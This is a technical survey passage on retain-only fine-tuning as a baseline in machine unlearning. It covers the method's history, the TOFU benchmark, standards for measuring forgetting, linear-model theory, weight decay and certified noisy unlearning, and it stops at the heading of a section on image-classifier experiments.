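# Fine-tuning on retained data only as a baseline in machine unlearning benchmarks

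## What the baseline is and what it is measured against

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data. That data may be personal information that someone wants removed under a privacy law, wrongly labeled examples, a copyrighted book or dangerous technical knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data achieves this, but it takes about as much computation as the first training run, so researchers look for shortcuts. The simplest is to continue training the model on only the data that may stay. This is called retain-only fine-tuning, and result tables usually list it as FT or Fine-tune. Papers that propose a new unlearning method often include it as a baseline, a simple comparison that the new method should beat.

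A developer who wants a large language model without knowledge of some topic can filter that topic out of the training text and train a new model from scratch. The developer can instead continue pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) on an existing model with the topic filtered out, which takes far less compute. This second approach is retain-only fine-tuning on a much larger scale, so the benchmark results for the baseline bear on whether it can work.

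### Forget set, retain set and the two models

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained a small image network to identify the faces of ten celebrities. Suppose one of the ten wants a hundred of her photographs removed from the training data. Those photographs are the forget set, D_F, and all the other training photographs, including the rest of hers, are the retain set, D_R. The original model, with weights θ_O, is trained on both sets. The retrained model, with weights θ_R, is trained in the same way on the retain set alone. It is the reference because it shows how the network would behave if it had never been trained on the forget set. The target knowledge is whatever the original model learned because the forget set was in its training data.

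In this strict usage, which *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) also follows, the retain and forget sets do not overlap and together make up the whole training set, and the forget set is much smaller. Some language-model benchmarks use the terms more loosely. Where nobody can reassemble the full training text, the "retain set" is a substitute corpus of harmless material, and the model is meant to forget a topic rather than the contribution of particular documents.

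### The procedure

1. Load the weights of the original model: θ ← θ_O.
2. Draw a batch B of examples at random from the retain set.
3. Compute the ordinary training loss on the batch, L(B; θ), and take a step that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L(B; θ), where η is the learning rate, the size of the step. For classifiers and language models the loss is normally cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct label or the correct next word.
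4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed budget, usually a few epochs (passes through the data), and stop.

Fine-tuning on retained data does not use the forget set at any step, so it can be run without a copy of that data. Neither the loss nor the stopping rule depends on whether the model has forgotten it. The method relies instead on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when training continues without it. Golatkar and colleagues set the learning rate slightly high to encourage this, and *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes the same recipe, a few epochs on the retain set at a slightly larger learning rate.

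In the celebrity example, the original model already correctly names the person in every retained photograph, so fine-tuning on those photographs has little to correct and may barely change the weights.

### Three things with nearly the same name

Published tables mix up the baseline, the retrained model and a component of other methods. The confusion is worst on the benchmark that *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced, in which a language model learns invented facts about 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget a few of them. Every model on TOFU starts as a pretrained language model, so "fine-tuned on the retain set" can describe both the baseline and the retrained model used as the reference. The retrained model is the pretrained model after fine-tuning on the retained authors only, while the baseline is a model that has already learned all 200 authors and is then trained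 further on the retained ones.

Some papers describe the reference model in terms that could also describe the baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes its retrained model as "fine-tuned exclusively on the retain set", and *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) has a "reference model tuned on the retain set only". *Revisiting the Past* (2025) instead calls the reference the "ideal model". In image work, *Erase at the Core* (2026) applies both "retain-only" and "baseline" to a network trained from scratch. The TOFU results in *MEOW* (2024) include a "Retain Model" row with a perfect forgetting score of 1.00 at every forget-set size. This row shows the reference model scored against itself, but a reader could mistake it for a very successful baseline.

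A row in a results table is the baseline if training started from the original model's weights, and the reference if it started from weights that were never trained on the forget set.

The remaining source of confusion is the retain loss. Most unlearning methods push the model away from the forget set, which damages its other abilities, and they repair the damage by training on retained data as well. In its simplest form such a method minimises

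−L(D_F; θ) + λL(D_R; θ),

where the first term drives the loss on the forget set up (gradient ascent), the second is the retain loss, and λ sets the balance. Without the first term, what remains is the baseline's own objective. The combination need not be simultaneous. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one method that spends half its epochs on gradient ascent and the other half on fine-tuning with the remaining data, and others that alternate between the two. A good score for such a method tells the reader nothing about what the retained data would have done alone.

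| | Training starts from | Training data | Usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only fine-tuning | the original model | retain set | FT, Fine-tune, Finetune |
| Retrained model | weights untouched by the forget set | retain set | Retrain, Retain Model, ideal model, reference model |
| Retain loss | the original model | retain set, next to a separate forgetting term | part of a named method, with no row of its own |

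*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) covers ℓ1-sparse unlearning, one of a few methods that closely resemble the baseline. This method trains on the retain set alone but adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to shrink connections the retained data does not need. Tables list it separately from the plain baseline, which has no such penalty.

### Where the baseline came from

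Golatkar and colleagues tried to remove information from a network's weights by adding carefully shaped noise. They compared this with four procedures that "may intuitively provide some degree of forgetting", including fine-tuning on the remaining data, which provided almost none. After fine-tuning, the network still named all hundred of the celebrity's photographs correctly, as the original had, while the retrained network got 15.3% of them wrong. When the forget set was every photograph of one person, the fine-tuned network still made no errors, while the retrained network got them all wrong because it had no reason to give that name. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, fine-tuning to remove a whole class gave an error of 10.0% on that class, compared with 100% for retraining. They concluded that catastrophic forgetting is not the right route to selective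 forgetting.

Warnecke and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, applied the baseline to text. They trained a character-level language model with 3.3 million parameters on *Alice in Wonderland*, after inserting many copies of a sentence in which Alice gives a telephone number. They then fine-tuned it for one more epoch on a corrected copy of the data, in which the inserted sentence was altered rather than removed. They measured the result by exposure, a score that rises as the model ranks the secret number higher among all sequences of the same length. For a 20-digit number, the average exposure was 99 in the original model, 57 after fine-tuning and 0 after retraining. The spread across fine-tuning runs was 73, larger than the average, because some runs removed much of the number and others very little. They traced this variation to the order of the training data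 and found that more epochs did not easily fix it. The fine-tuned model still predicted the novel's text very well, but they called that performance misleading because a model can score well on everything else and still reveal the number.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) reported the most favourable of the early results in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. They reasoned that the early layers of a deep network hold generic features and the later layers hold features specific to a dataset, so unlearning could leave the early layers frozen. Their method CF-k ("catastrophically forgetting the last k layers") continues training only the last k layers on the retain set, while EU-k resets those layers and trains them from scratch. On a five-class subset of CIFAR-10 with one class to remove, the original network recognised 98.0% of that class's training images.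 This fell to 18.3% after CF-1 and 15.6% after CF-10. CF-1 took 4.4 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for full retraining.

That is much more forgetting than Golatkar and colleagues saw, though different training recipes may explain part of the gap. But Goel and colleagues also had reason to distrust the class-removal test, and they devised a harder one. They swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, trained on the result, and then used each method to unlearn the mislabelled images. Networks in which only the last layer had changed still confused cats with dogs, even when that layer had been reset and retrained. Goel and colleagues presented CF-k and EU-k as simple analytical tools and did not expect either to become a gold standard.

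### Why authors keep including it

Fine-tuning on retained data is attractive first because it is fast. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning took roughly a thirtieth of the run time of retraining on CIFAR-10 (2.53 against 82.00). Test accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.41% for fine-tuning and 94.81% for retraining, as one would expect when the model gets more training on the data it is supposed to handle well.

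The saving depends on the size of the retain set, though. Maini and colleagues require that the computation used for unlearning on TOFU grow only with the size of the forget set. In the smallest task, which forgets 2 of 200 authors, one full pass over the retained questions would involve 99 times as much data as the forget set. Under that rule, the baseline can train on only a small sample of the retain set.

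The baseline also measures how much forgetting further training causes by itself. A method that forgets no more than this has gained nothing from its unlearning-specific steps. *Don't Forget Too Much* (2024), which tries to remove a single visual feature from an image classifier, makes this reasoning explicit. Its fine-tuning baseline trains only on images without the feature, and the paper counts it as support for the proposed method if that method works where the baseline fails.

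Cadet and colleagues compared 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers, running three hyperparameter searches of 100 trials for each. With this tuning, fine-tuning was a reliable baseline and one of three methods they single out for consistency across datasets, while gradient ascent alone did badly throughout. Of those three, they credit all but fine-tuning with resisting the strongest version of membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. So an untuned fine-tuning baseline probably understates what the method can do, and beating it is weaker evidence than it seems.

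### Two yardsticks

Whether any of these methods has worked depends on what counts as forgetting, and the literature uses two standards.

One is likeness to the retrained model. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many different sets of weights, and Golatkar and colleagues state the standard in terms of distributions:

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_R) ) = 0.

Here w is the trained weights, D is the full training set, S is the unlearning procedure, and S₀ is some procedure that does not depend on the forget set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. If the equation holds, nobody can tell from the weights whether the forget set was used. Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for deep networks, so most papers compare outputs instead. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny,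 2025) develops methods that aim to make predictions similar to those of a retrained model on both forgotten and retained examples.

TOFU's version of this standard is forget quality, the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the unlearned and retrained models respond alike on the forget set. A value of 1 means that the test finds no difference. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. This threshold is generous, since a high p-value shows only that the test failed to find a difference. The measure is also sensitive. In the experiments in *Revisiting the Past*, its values were often so low that methods were hard to compare, and the paper moved the scores to an appendix.

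The other standard is whether the model has lost the target knowledge in absolute terms. This is measured by how badly the model does on the forget set or the topic, with no reference model needed. Image papers report unlearning accuracy (UA), which despite its name is the error rate on the forget set (100% minus accuracy). Language-model papers often report ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the true one using their longest common subsequence of words.

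The two standards give different results because a retrained model can usually classify some of the deleted data correctly. The network trained without the hundred photographs still named about 85 of them, since it had learned the woman's face from her other pictures. Under the standard of likeness, the target is therefore 15.3% error, and 100% error would be a failure, though it would be the best possible score under the standard of absolute loss. An error of 100% could even reveal the deletion, because a network that misclassified all of those photographs and no others would make them stand out.

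A method can also have a small gap to the retrained model even if it has done nothing. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) compares unlearning on randomly chosen forget sets with unlearning on sets picked to make forgetting as hard as possible. With a ResNet-50, retraining without the forget set gave an error of 5.56% on the random set and 0.00% on the hard one, so the retrained model classified every hard example correctly without having trained on any of them. In another setting of the same comparison, retain-only fine-tuning had an error of 0.07% on the hard set, within 0.06 points of the retrained model. That is a nearly perfect match, but the fine-tuned model still classified almost the whole forget set correctly, and the original model, with no unlearning applied, would probably have matched the retrained model about as well.

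Language models often err in the opposite direction. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several competing methods had ROUGE scores on TOFU's forget set far below the retrained model's, and attributes this to mostly nonsensical answers. The unlearned models had lost the target knowledge, but they no longer behaved like a model that had never been trained on it. *MEOW* finds a similar problem with methods that teach the model to reply "I don't know". Their forget quality falls because the retrained model does not answer that way.

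Goel and colleagues doubt that likeness to one particular retrained model is the right test. A randomly initialised network contains no information about the forget set, yet it would score very badly against that model. They also prove that two networks can have arbitrarily close weights and nearly equal test error but still differ about as much as possible in fairness and in robustness to adversarial inputs.

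Which standard to apply depends on why someone wants the data removed. A person who withdraws her photographs can reasonably ask for the model that would have existed without them, but she has no claim on what that model would have learned anyway. Someone worried about weapons knowledge cares whether the model can still answer the question, even if a model trained only on filtered text could answer it too. Filtered continuation raises both concerns. The absolute test is easy to run, since it only requires asking the model questions about the filtered topic. The likeness test requires a second model pretrained on filtered text from the first step, and filtered continuation was meant to avoid that extra pretraining.

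## What theory predicts when training sees only retained data

The celebrity example suggested that fine-tuning may barely change a model that already fits its retained data. Ding and colleagues proved this for linear regression. In their setting, fine-tuning on retained data leaves every weight unchanged, so the model forgets nothing.

### Fine-tuning in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the products, written x·w. Ding and colleagues assume that the correct answers follow such a rule exactly, y = x·w\*, with no noise in the labels. They also assume that the model is overparameterised, which means that it has more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, so the definition of each model has to specify which one training finds:

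- The original model w_O is the shortest weight vector (smallest ‖w‖) that fits every example in D_F and D_R.
- The fine-tuned model w_FT is the vector closest to w_O (smallest ‖w − w_O‖) that fits the fine-tuning examples, which are some or all of D_R.
- The retrained model w_R is the shortest vector that fits every example in D_R.

These definitions match what gradient descent does with a squared error. Each gradient step changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. Descent from zero therefore ends at the shortest perfect fit, and descent from w_O ends at the perfect fit nearest to w_O.

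Ding and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that when the retained and forgotten examples have no features in common, the fine-tuned model has zero loss on both the retain set and the forget set. The retrained model also has zero loss on the retain set, but its loss on the forget set equals the average of the squared forgotten answers. This is because it has no weight on the features that only the forgotten examples use, so it predicts 0 for all of them.

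Their explanation uses a projection formula:

w_FT = (I − P_T)w_O + P_T w\*_R.

P_T is the projection onto the fine-tuning inputs. It keeps the part of a weight vector that affects predictions on those inputs and drops the rest, which I − P_T keeps. The vector w\*_R is the part of w\* that belongs to the retained features, and w\*_F is the part that belongs to the forgotten ones. Fine-tuning thus overwrites only what affects the fine-tuning data. To see what it writes there, substitute w_O = Pw\*, where P projects onto all the training inputs:

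w_FT = Pw\*_R + (P − P_T)w\*_F.

The fine-tuning inputs are zero on every forgotten feature, so P_T w\*_F = 0. The right-hand side becomes P(w\*_R + w\*_F) = Pw\* = w_O. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the retained part of the weights unchanged.

The same result follows more directly from the fact that the original model fits all the data, including the retained data. The closest vector to w_O that fits the retained data is w_O itself. This argument does not depend on which features the two sets share, so it also explains Theorem 2, in which Ding and colleagues let the sets share features. The fine-tuned model again has zero loss on both sets. The overlap changes only the retrained model, which can now predict some of the forgotten answers from what it learned about the shared features.

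Ding and colleagues checked both theorems in a simulation with 40 features, 30 retained examples and 10 forgotten ones, once with no common features and once with 8. They varied the number of retained examples used for fine-tuning from 1 to 29. The fine-tuned model's loss on the forget set stayed at zero throughout.

Overparameterisation is the most important assumption, because it allows the original model to fit all the training data. Assuming no label noise is mainly a convenience, since a model with more weights than examples can usually fit noisy labels exactly too, and fine-tuning on the retained data would then still leave it unchanged. The minimum-norm rule determines what the retrained model predicts on unseen data, and therefore how far the fine-tuned model's predictions are from it. Linearity lets us calculate exactly where gradient descent ends.

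### Two examples with two weights

Take a model with two weights, currently w_O = (2, 3).

Suppose the retained and forgotten examples have no features in common. The retained example is (1, 0) with answer 2, and the forgotten example is (0, 1) with answer 3. The original weights, (2, 3), fit both examples. Retraining on the retained example alone requires the first weight to be 2 and leaves the second unconstrained, so the solution with the smallest norm is (2, 0). The retrained model predicts 0 for the forgotten example, a squared error of 9. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, where the error on the retained example is already 0. The gradient is the error times the input, so it is also zero. The weights don't change, and the model still answers 3 for the forgotten example.

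Now let the retained example be (1, 1) with answer 5, so that it shares one feature with the same forgotten example. The original weights again fit both, since 2 + 3 = 5. Retraining finds the shortest pair of weights that add up to 5, which is (2.5, 2.5). The retrained model predicts 2.5 for the forgotten example, whose true answer is 3. Its squared error is 0.25, because the retained example provides a good deal of information about the second weight. Fine-tuning again starts with zero error, so the weights do not change.

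Judged by similarity to the retrained model, the baseline fails by much more when the forgotten and retained data have no common features, because it answers 3 and the retrained model answers 0. With a common feature, it answers 3 and the retrained model answers 2.5, so a benchmark with a lot of overlap could score the two models as nearly alike. In both cases, fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged because the gradient is zero, so more epochs or a higher learning rate would not help.

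The results of Ding and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments differ slightly from the theory, because the fine-tuned network lost some accuracy on the class it was meant to forget. One reason is that cross-entropy, unlike squared error, reaches zero only when the model gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1, so a real classifier always has some gradient left.

### Removing the forgotten weights first

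Ding and colleagues propose changing the starting point by setting to zero, before fine-tuning, the weights on features that only the forget set uses. In the example without common features, this turns (2, 3) into (2, 0), which is the retrained model. They prove in Theorem 3 that the method gives the retrained model whenever the two sets have distinct features.

The choice is harder when the retained and forgotten data share features. If the developer keeps the common features, the retained loss stays at zero. If the developer discards them, the retained loss can rise unless the fine-tuning examples cover everything the retain set needs. Ding and colleagues recommend keeping them and regard the effect on forgetting as negligible. In the example with a common feature, however, the forgotten input has no feature of its own to remove, so the model still predicts 3 for it. Discarding the common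 weight gives (2, 0), which predicts 2 for the retained example instead of 5. Fine-tuning then moves the weights to the nearest pair that adds up to 5, (3.5, 1.5), and the model predicts 1.5 for the forgotten input, where the retrained model predicts 2.5.

A neural network has no labelled features to switch off, so the practical version, Retention-Based Masking, selects which weights to update. It computes the gradient of the retained loss at the original weights, treats weights with a large gradient as important to the retained data, and updates only the others. It trains these on randomly relabelled forget examples together with a retain loss. The method that works therefore uses the forget set, which the baseline never does.

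### When the retained loss is not zero

Most models do not fit their retained data perfectly, so fine-tuning does move them. The question becomes whether the movement raises or lowers the loss on the forget set. Let g_F and g_R be the gradients of the forget loss and the retained loss at the current weights. One fine-tuning step changes the weights to θ − ηg_R. For a small step, the change in any function is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

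L(D_F; θ − ηg_R) − L(D_F; θ) ≈ −η⟨g_F, g_R⟩,

where ⟨g_F, g_R⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, derive the same expression with the opposite sign, because they study gradient ascent on the forget set. There are three cases:

- If the inner product is positive, the forget loss falls. The retained data reinforces the target knowledge.
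- If it is zero, the forget loss stays the same to a first approximation.
- If it is negative, the forget loss rises. The retained data interferes with the target knowledge, which is the effect the baseline relies on.

The two-weight model shows all three. Suppose it has not quite learned the example to be forgotten, so that its weights are (2, 2.8) and it outputs 2.8 instead of 3. The loss is half the squared error, so the forget loss is 0.02 and g_F = (0, −0.2). The table gives the effect of one step with η = 0.1 on each of three possible retained examples.

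| Retained example | g_R | ⟨g_F, g_R⟩ | Predicted change in forget loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) → 5 | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.04 | −0.0040 | −0.0038 |
| (1, 0) → 2.2 | (−0.2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) → 4 | (0.8, 0.8) | −0.16 | +0.0160 | +0.0192 |

Reinforcement happens in the top row because the retained example follows the same rule as the forgotten one, as the celebrity's other photographs do. Interference happens in the bottom row because the retained example contradicts what the model learned. Catastrophic forgetting usually arises this way, when a model moves on to a new task that needs different weights. Retain-only fine-tuning has no new task because its data is part of the old training set, and the original model found weights that suit both the retained and the forgotten data.

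The prediction in the table is slightly off because it ignores a second-order term, ½η²g_R·H_F·g_R, where H_F describes how sharply the forget loss curves. This term matters when the original model has memorised the forget set so well that its forget loss is at a minimum. Then g_F is zero, the inner product vanishes, and any movement either raises the forget loss or leaves it unchanged. So fine-tuning can cause some forgetting even when the two sets do not conflict, because it disturbs the weights. A larger learning rate increases the disturbance, which may be why the usual recipe sets the rate slightly high. Only experiments can show how much this disturbance adds up to over a long run.

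Kim and colleagues measured these gradients on TOFU. They chose 20 of the 200 fictitious authors and trained a model on some of the facts about each, along with the retained authors. The model gave the correct retained answers a probability of 0.995, a loss of about 0.005 per token, which leaves very little to correct. They then ran gradient ascent on five facts about each of the 20 authors. After 60 steps, the probability of those facts had fallen to 0.312. The probability of other facts about the same authors fell to 0.624, only slightly below the 0.658 for facts about the retained authors. The targeted gradient overlapped little with the retained gradient.

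On TOFU, the middle case is probably the closest description, and the baseline should do almost nothing to the forgotten authors in either direction. This prediction is tentative because Kim and colleagues computed the overlaps during a run of gradient ascent, in which the model was steadily losing accuracy, and they describe the formula as a guide to the sign and relative size of single-step effects. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas TOFU experiments normally use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. With AdamW, a tiny gradient can still move a weight by roughly the learning rate, so a near-zero loss does not guarantee near-zero movement. The effect on the forgotten authors then depends on the overlap between g_F and the rescaled retained gradient.

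The inner product of the forget-set and retained-data gradients is the same whichever set the training uses. If the two sets overlap heavily, gradient ascent on the forget set damages the model's other abilities, and gradient descent on the retained data tends to restore the target knowledge.

### How much weight decay can remove

Fine-tuning usually also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, even weights that have no retained gradient. AdamW does this separately from the gradient step, multiplying each weight by 1 − ηc, where c is the decay coefficient. In the example without common features, decay would pull the forgotten weight from 3 towards 0, while the retained gradient would hold the other weight near 2. Given enough steps, this would produce the retrained model.

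TOFU runs are much too short for that. *SEPS* (2025), which follows the original TOFU setup, uses a decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32. In the task that forgets 10% of the authors, the retain set contains 180 authors with 20 questions each, or 3,600 questions. That makes 112.5 batches per epoch and about 563 steps in five epochs. The calculation is short:

- Shrinkage per step: 1 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁷.
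- Shrinkage over the run: 563 × 1 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.006%.

The forgotten weight in the example would go from 3 to 2.9998. The actual shrinkage is smaller, about 0.003%, because the learning rate in *SEPS* rises from zero during the first epoch and then falls back to zero, averaging about half its peak. The highest rate that *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) tried for the same 7-billion-weight model was ten times that of *SEPS*, which would give about 0.06% if held constant. If the baseline also follows TOFU's rule that computation should grow only with the forget set, and so trains on 400 questions per epoch, the shrinkage falls to about 0.0006%.

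At the constant rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, weight decay would take about 6.9 million steps, or more than 60,000 epochs of TOFU's retain set, to halve an unused weight. Decay therefore cannot explain any forgetting that the baseline shows on this benchmark. However, its effect depends on the product of the learning rate, the decay and the number of steps, which can be large in longer training with stronger settings. For example, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the product is 1, and a weight that nothing else acts on would shrink to about 37% of its size.

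Even so, weight decay would not directly cause forgetting. Neural networks rarely store knowledge in weights that the retained data never uses, and training keeps restoring the weights that the data does use. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, so shrinking all the weights that feed such a layer by the same factor does not change the output. When a developer trains a small added adapter instead of the full weights, decay acts on the adapter and pulls the model back towards the original.

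### Where the procedure provably works

Fine-tuning on retained data does reach the retrained model when the retained loss has exactly one minimum and descent from any starting point leads there. For example, a model might be a single number w, with a loss equal to half the average squared distance to the labels. The best w is then the average of the labels. If the retained labels are 2 and 4 and the forgotten label is 9, the original model has w = 5 and the retrained model has w = 3. Since 5 is not the best fit to the retained labels, the retained loss has a gradient of 2 there, and fine-tuning moves w towards 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the remaining distance, so w is 3.002 after ten steps.

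Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, proved a general version of this result. They require the loss on each example to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature m. They also require its curvature never to exceed M and its slope never to exceed L. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train on all n examples by gradient descent until the weights are close to the minimum.
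2. When a deletion request arrives, remove the example from the data.
3. Continue gradient descent on the remaining data from the current weights, for a fixed number of steps I.
4. Add random Gaussian noise to every weight before publishing the model.

Step 3 is the baseline. Two facts make it sufficient. Removing one example moves the minimum by at most 2L/(mn), so the old weights are already close to the new target. And each step of descent shrinks the remaining distance by a factor of at least γ = (M − m)/(M + m), so a few steps take the weights closer still. A model trained from scratch on the remaining data ends near the same point. What separates the two is a small gap of known size, at most

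(8L/mn) · γᴵ/(1 − γᴵ).

The noise in step 4 masks this gap. Neel and colleagues choose its size so that the published model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained one, meaning that the probability of any set of outcomes differs between the two procedures by at most a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance δ. An observer who sees the weights can hardly tell which procedure produced them. This is an approximate version of the likeness standard that Golatkar and colleagues wrote as a divergence of zero.

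For example, suppose L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1 and n = 10,000. Deleting one example then moves the minimum by at most 0.002, and γ is about 0.82. After 20 steps, the updated weights are at most about 0.00015 from the retrained weights. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula in their Theorem 3.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0007 on each weight. If any two possible weight vectors are at most 10 apart, retraining to the same accuracy takes about 63 steps instead of 20.

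The guarantee also holds for a long sequence of deletions and additions, and the work per request does not grow with the length of the sequence. This requires the developer to keep the noiseless weights secret and start the next update from them. Neel and colleagues prove a similar result for a developer who stores only the published, noisy weights, but each request then takes somewhat more steps because gradient descent first has to recover from the noise.

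The result does not cover the linear examples with weights (2, 3), where the retained loss is convex but has a whole line of minima. For such losses, Neel and colleagues add a penalty (m/2)‖θ‖², which makes the loss strongly convex and its minimum unique. A stronger penalty speeds convergence and reduces the noise needed, but it moves the model further from the weights that fit the data best.

With such a penalty, fine-tuning in the example without common features does approach the retrained solution. Only the penalty acts on the forgotten weight, so each step multiplies it by 1 − ηm, as weight decay does. A unique optimum is therefore not enough to make fine-tuning practical, since the speed depends on the curvature in the direction that needs to change. At TOFU's settings, the forgotten weight would take about 46 million steps to shrink by 99%.

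### Why language models have no single optimum

A language model fails the condition of a unique minimum for several reasons. The TOFU model has about 7 billion weights and its fine-tuning set has 4,000 short questions and answers, so a vast number of weight settings can fit the data. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, also gives different weights that compute the same function. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving those out of it has the same effect. Each minimum for such a network therefore belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones, which a strongly convex loss cannot have.

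In a strongly convex problem, only the retrained model minimises the loss on the retained data. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) points out that an overparameterised model may already fit the retained data perfectly before unlearning. The original model then also minimises this loss, so minimising it is not enough to define successful unlearning. The gradient of the loss is also zero, so methods that rely on it cannot change the model. The paper proposes defining the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data, and searching for it along directions that do not affect the retained predictions.

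In a linear model, weights can move at right angles to the retained inputs without changing the outputs on those inputs. Suppose the original weights are (2, 3). If the retained and forgotten data share no features, the retained input is (1, 0) and the free direction is (0, 1). The shortest weight vector reachable along that direction is (2, 0). If they share a feature, the retained input is (1, 1), the free direction is (1, −1), and the shortest vector is (2.5, 2.5). Both results match retraining. Like the baseline, this procedure uses only the retained data and the original weights, but it adds an explicit preference for simpler models. Nothing in plain fine-tuning moves the weights away from the original.

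In the linear examples, matching the retrained model means reducing or redistributing weights that the original model already has. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show that in nonlinear models an unlearning method may instead have to learn a feature that the original never had. They construct a small nonlinear problem in which every input carries an easy shortcut that predicts the label. The inputs also contain a more complex signal, the product of two entries, which predicts the label in the retained group and the opposite label in the forgotten group. The two groups cancel over the full data, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Dolgova and colleagues prove that a model retrained without the forgotten group comes to depend on the product, while the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. This happens however small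 the forgotten group is.

Their theorems on unlearning cover random relabelling and gradient ascent but not plain fine-tuning, which they include only in their experiments. They tested unlearning 20% of the training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, from a small vision transformer. They then froze each model's internal features and trained a new final layer to classify flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained model, 89.7% for the original and 79.6% for the fine-tuned model. Their measure of missing retrained features, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.049 for the original and 0.139 for the fine-tuned model. So fine-tuning did change this network, contrary to the linear prediction, but on this measure it moved the network away from the retrained model. The experiment covers only one architecture and one set of training choices, and a lower learning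 rate might have changed the features less.

Dolgova and colleagues also prove that an unlearned and a retrained model can agree only temporarily. If the two give identical predictions on some inputs but compute them from different internal features, one more gradient step on the final layer, with the same example for both, can make their predictions differ. The squared differences in predictions, summed over one such step for each input and adjusted for step size, equal the squared difference between the two models' tables of feature similarities.

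### Adding noise when the loss is not convex

When there is no unique optimum, the remaining way to prove something about training on retained data is to make the starting point irrelevant. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) do this with noise in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. They state that plain fine-tuning on the retain set, even with weight decay, gives no formal guarantee. Their modified procedure scales the original weights down if their length exceeds a limit C₀. At each step, it limits the length of the retained gradient to C₁ and adds Gaussian noise to all the weights. C₀ bounds how far apart two starting points can be, and the noise gradually hides the remaining difference. The proof needs no assumption about the loss function.

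For their certificate, Koloskova and colleagues mainly compare their method's output with what the same noisy procedure would produce starting from a retrained model. Noise that ruined both models equally would also satisfy this comparison, so the guarantee has to be read together with accuracy.

The gradient-clipping method was tested on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights after a random 10% of the data was deleted, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. To reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, retraining took 30 epochs and the method took 23. The savings were smaller when the method was applied only to a new three-layer head on top of a frozen, public, pretrained image network. Reaching 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 then took 32 epochs with the method and 34 with retraining.

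In the noise phase of one CIFAR-10 run by Koloskova and colleagues, the learning rate is 0.01 and the regularisation strength is 50, so each step multiplies the weights by 0.5. The equivalent factor in the TOFU runs is 0.9999999. After 30 steps of the CIFAR-10 noise phase, accuracy had fallen almost to zero, and ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data then overtook retraining within about one epoch. They take the quick recovery as a sign that some of the original training survives. That is hard to reconcile with thirty halvings, which leave about one billionth of the original weights underneath much larger noise. The faster start may have another cause, such as a better scale for the weights.

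They also acknowledge that the method may be hard to scale to very large models. The noise has a fixed size per weight, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. In the run above, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a total length of about 35 at each step for 20,000 weights, compared with a limit of 20 on the original weights. The same noise on a model with 7 billion weights would have a length of about 21,000.

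Later work tries to reduce the accuracy lost to this noise. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) observe in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that many methods take their noise level from differential privacy, which has to protect against changes to any part of the dataset. Unlearning only has to hide which examples were deleted, given a particular retain set, so a developer can calibrate the noise to that set and use less of it. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) builds on the method of Koloskova and colleagues and, as its title indicates, tries to prevent the loss of accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a survey, still lists non-convexity as a key barrier to certified unlearning and noisy fine-tuning as the usual response.

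None of these guarantees cover plain fine-tuning. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) classes it as a heuristic, uncertified method. For a neural network, evidence that the baseline has removed something has to come from measurements on the network itself.

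## Experiments on image classifiers

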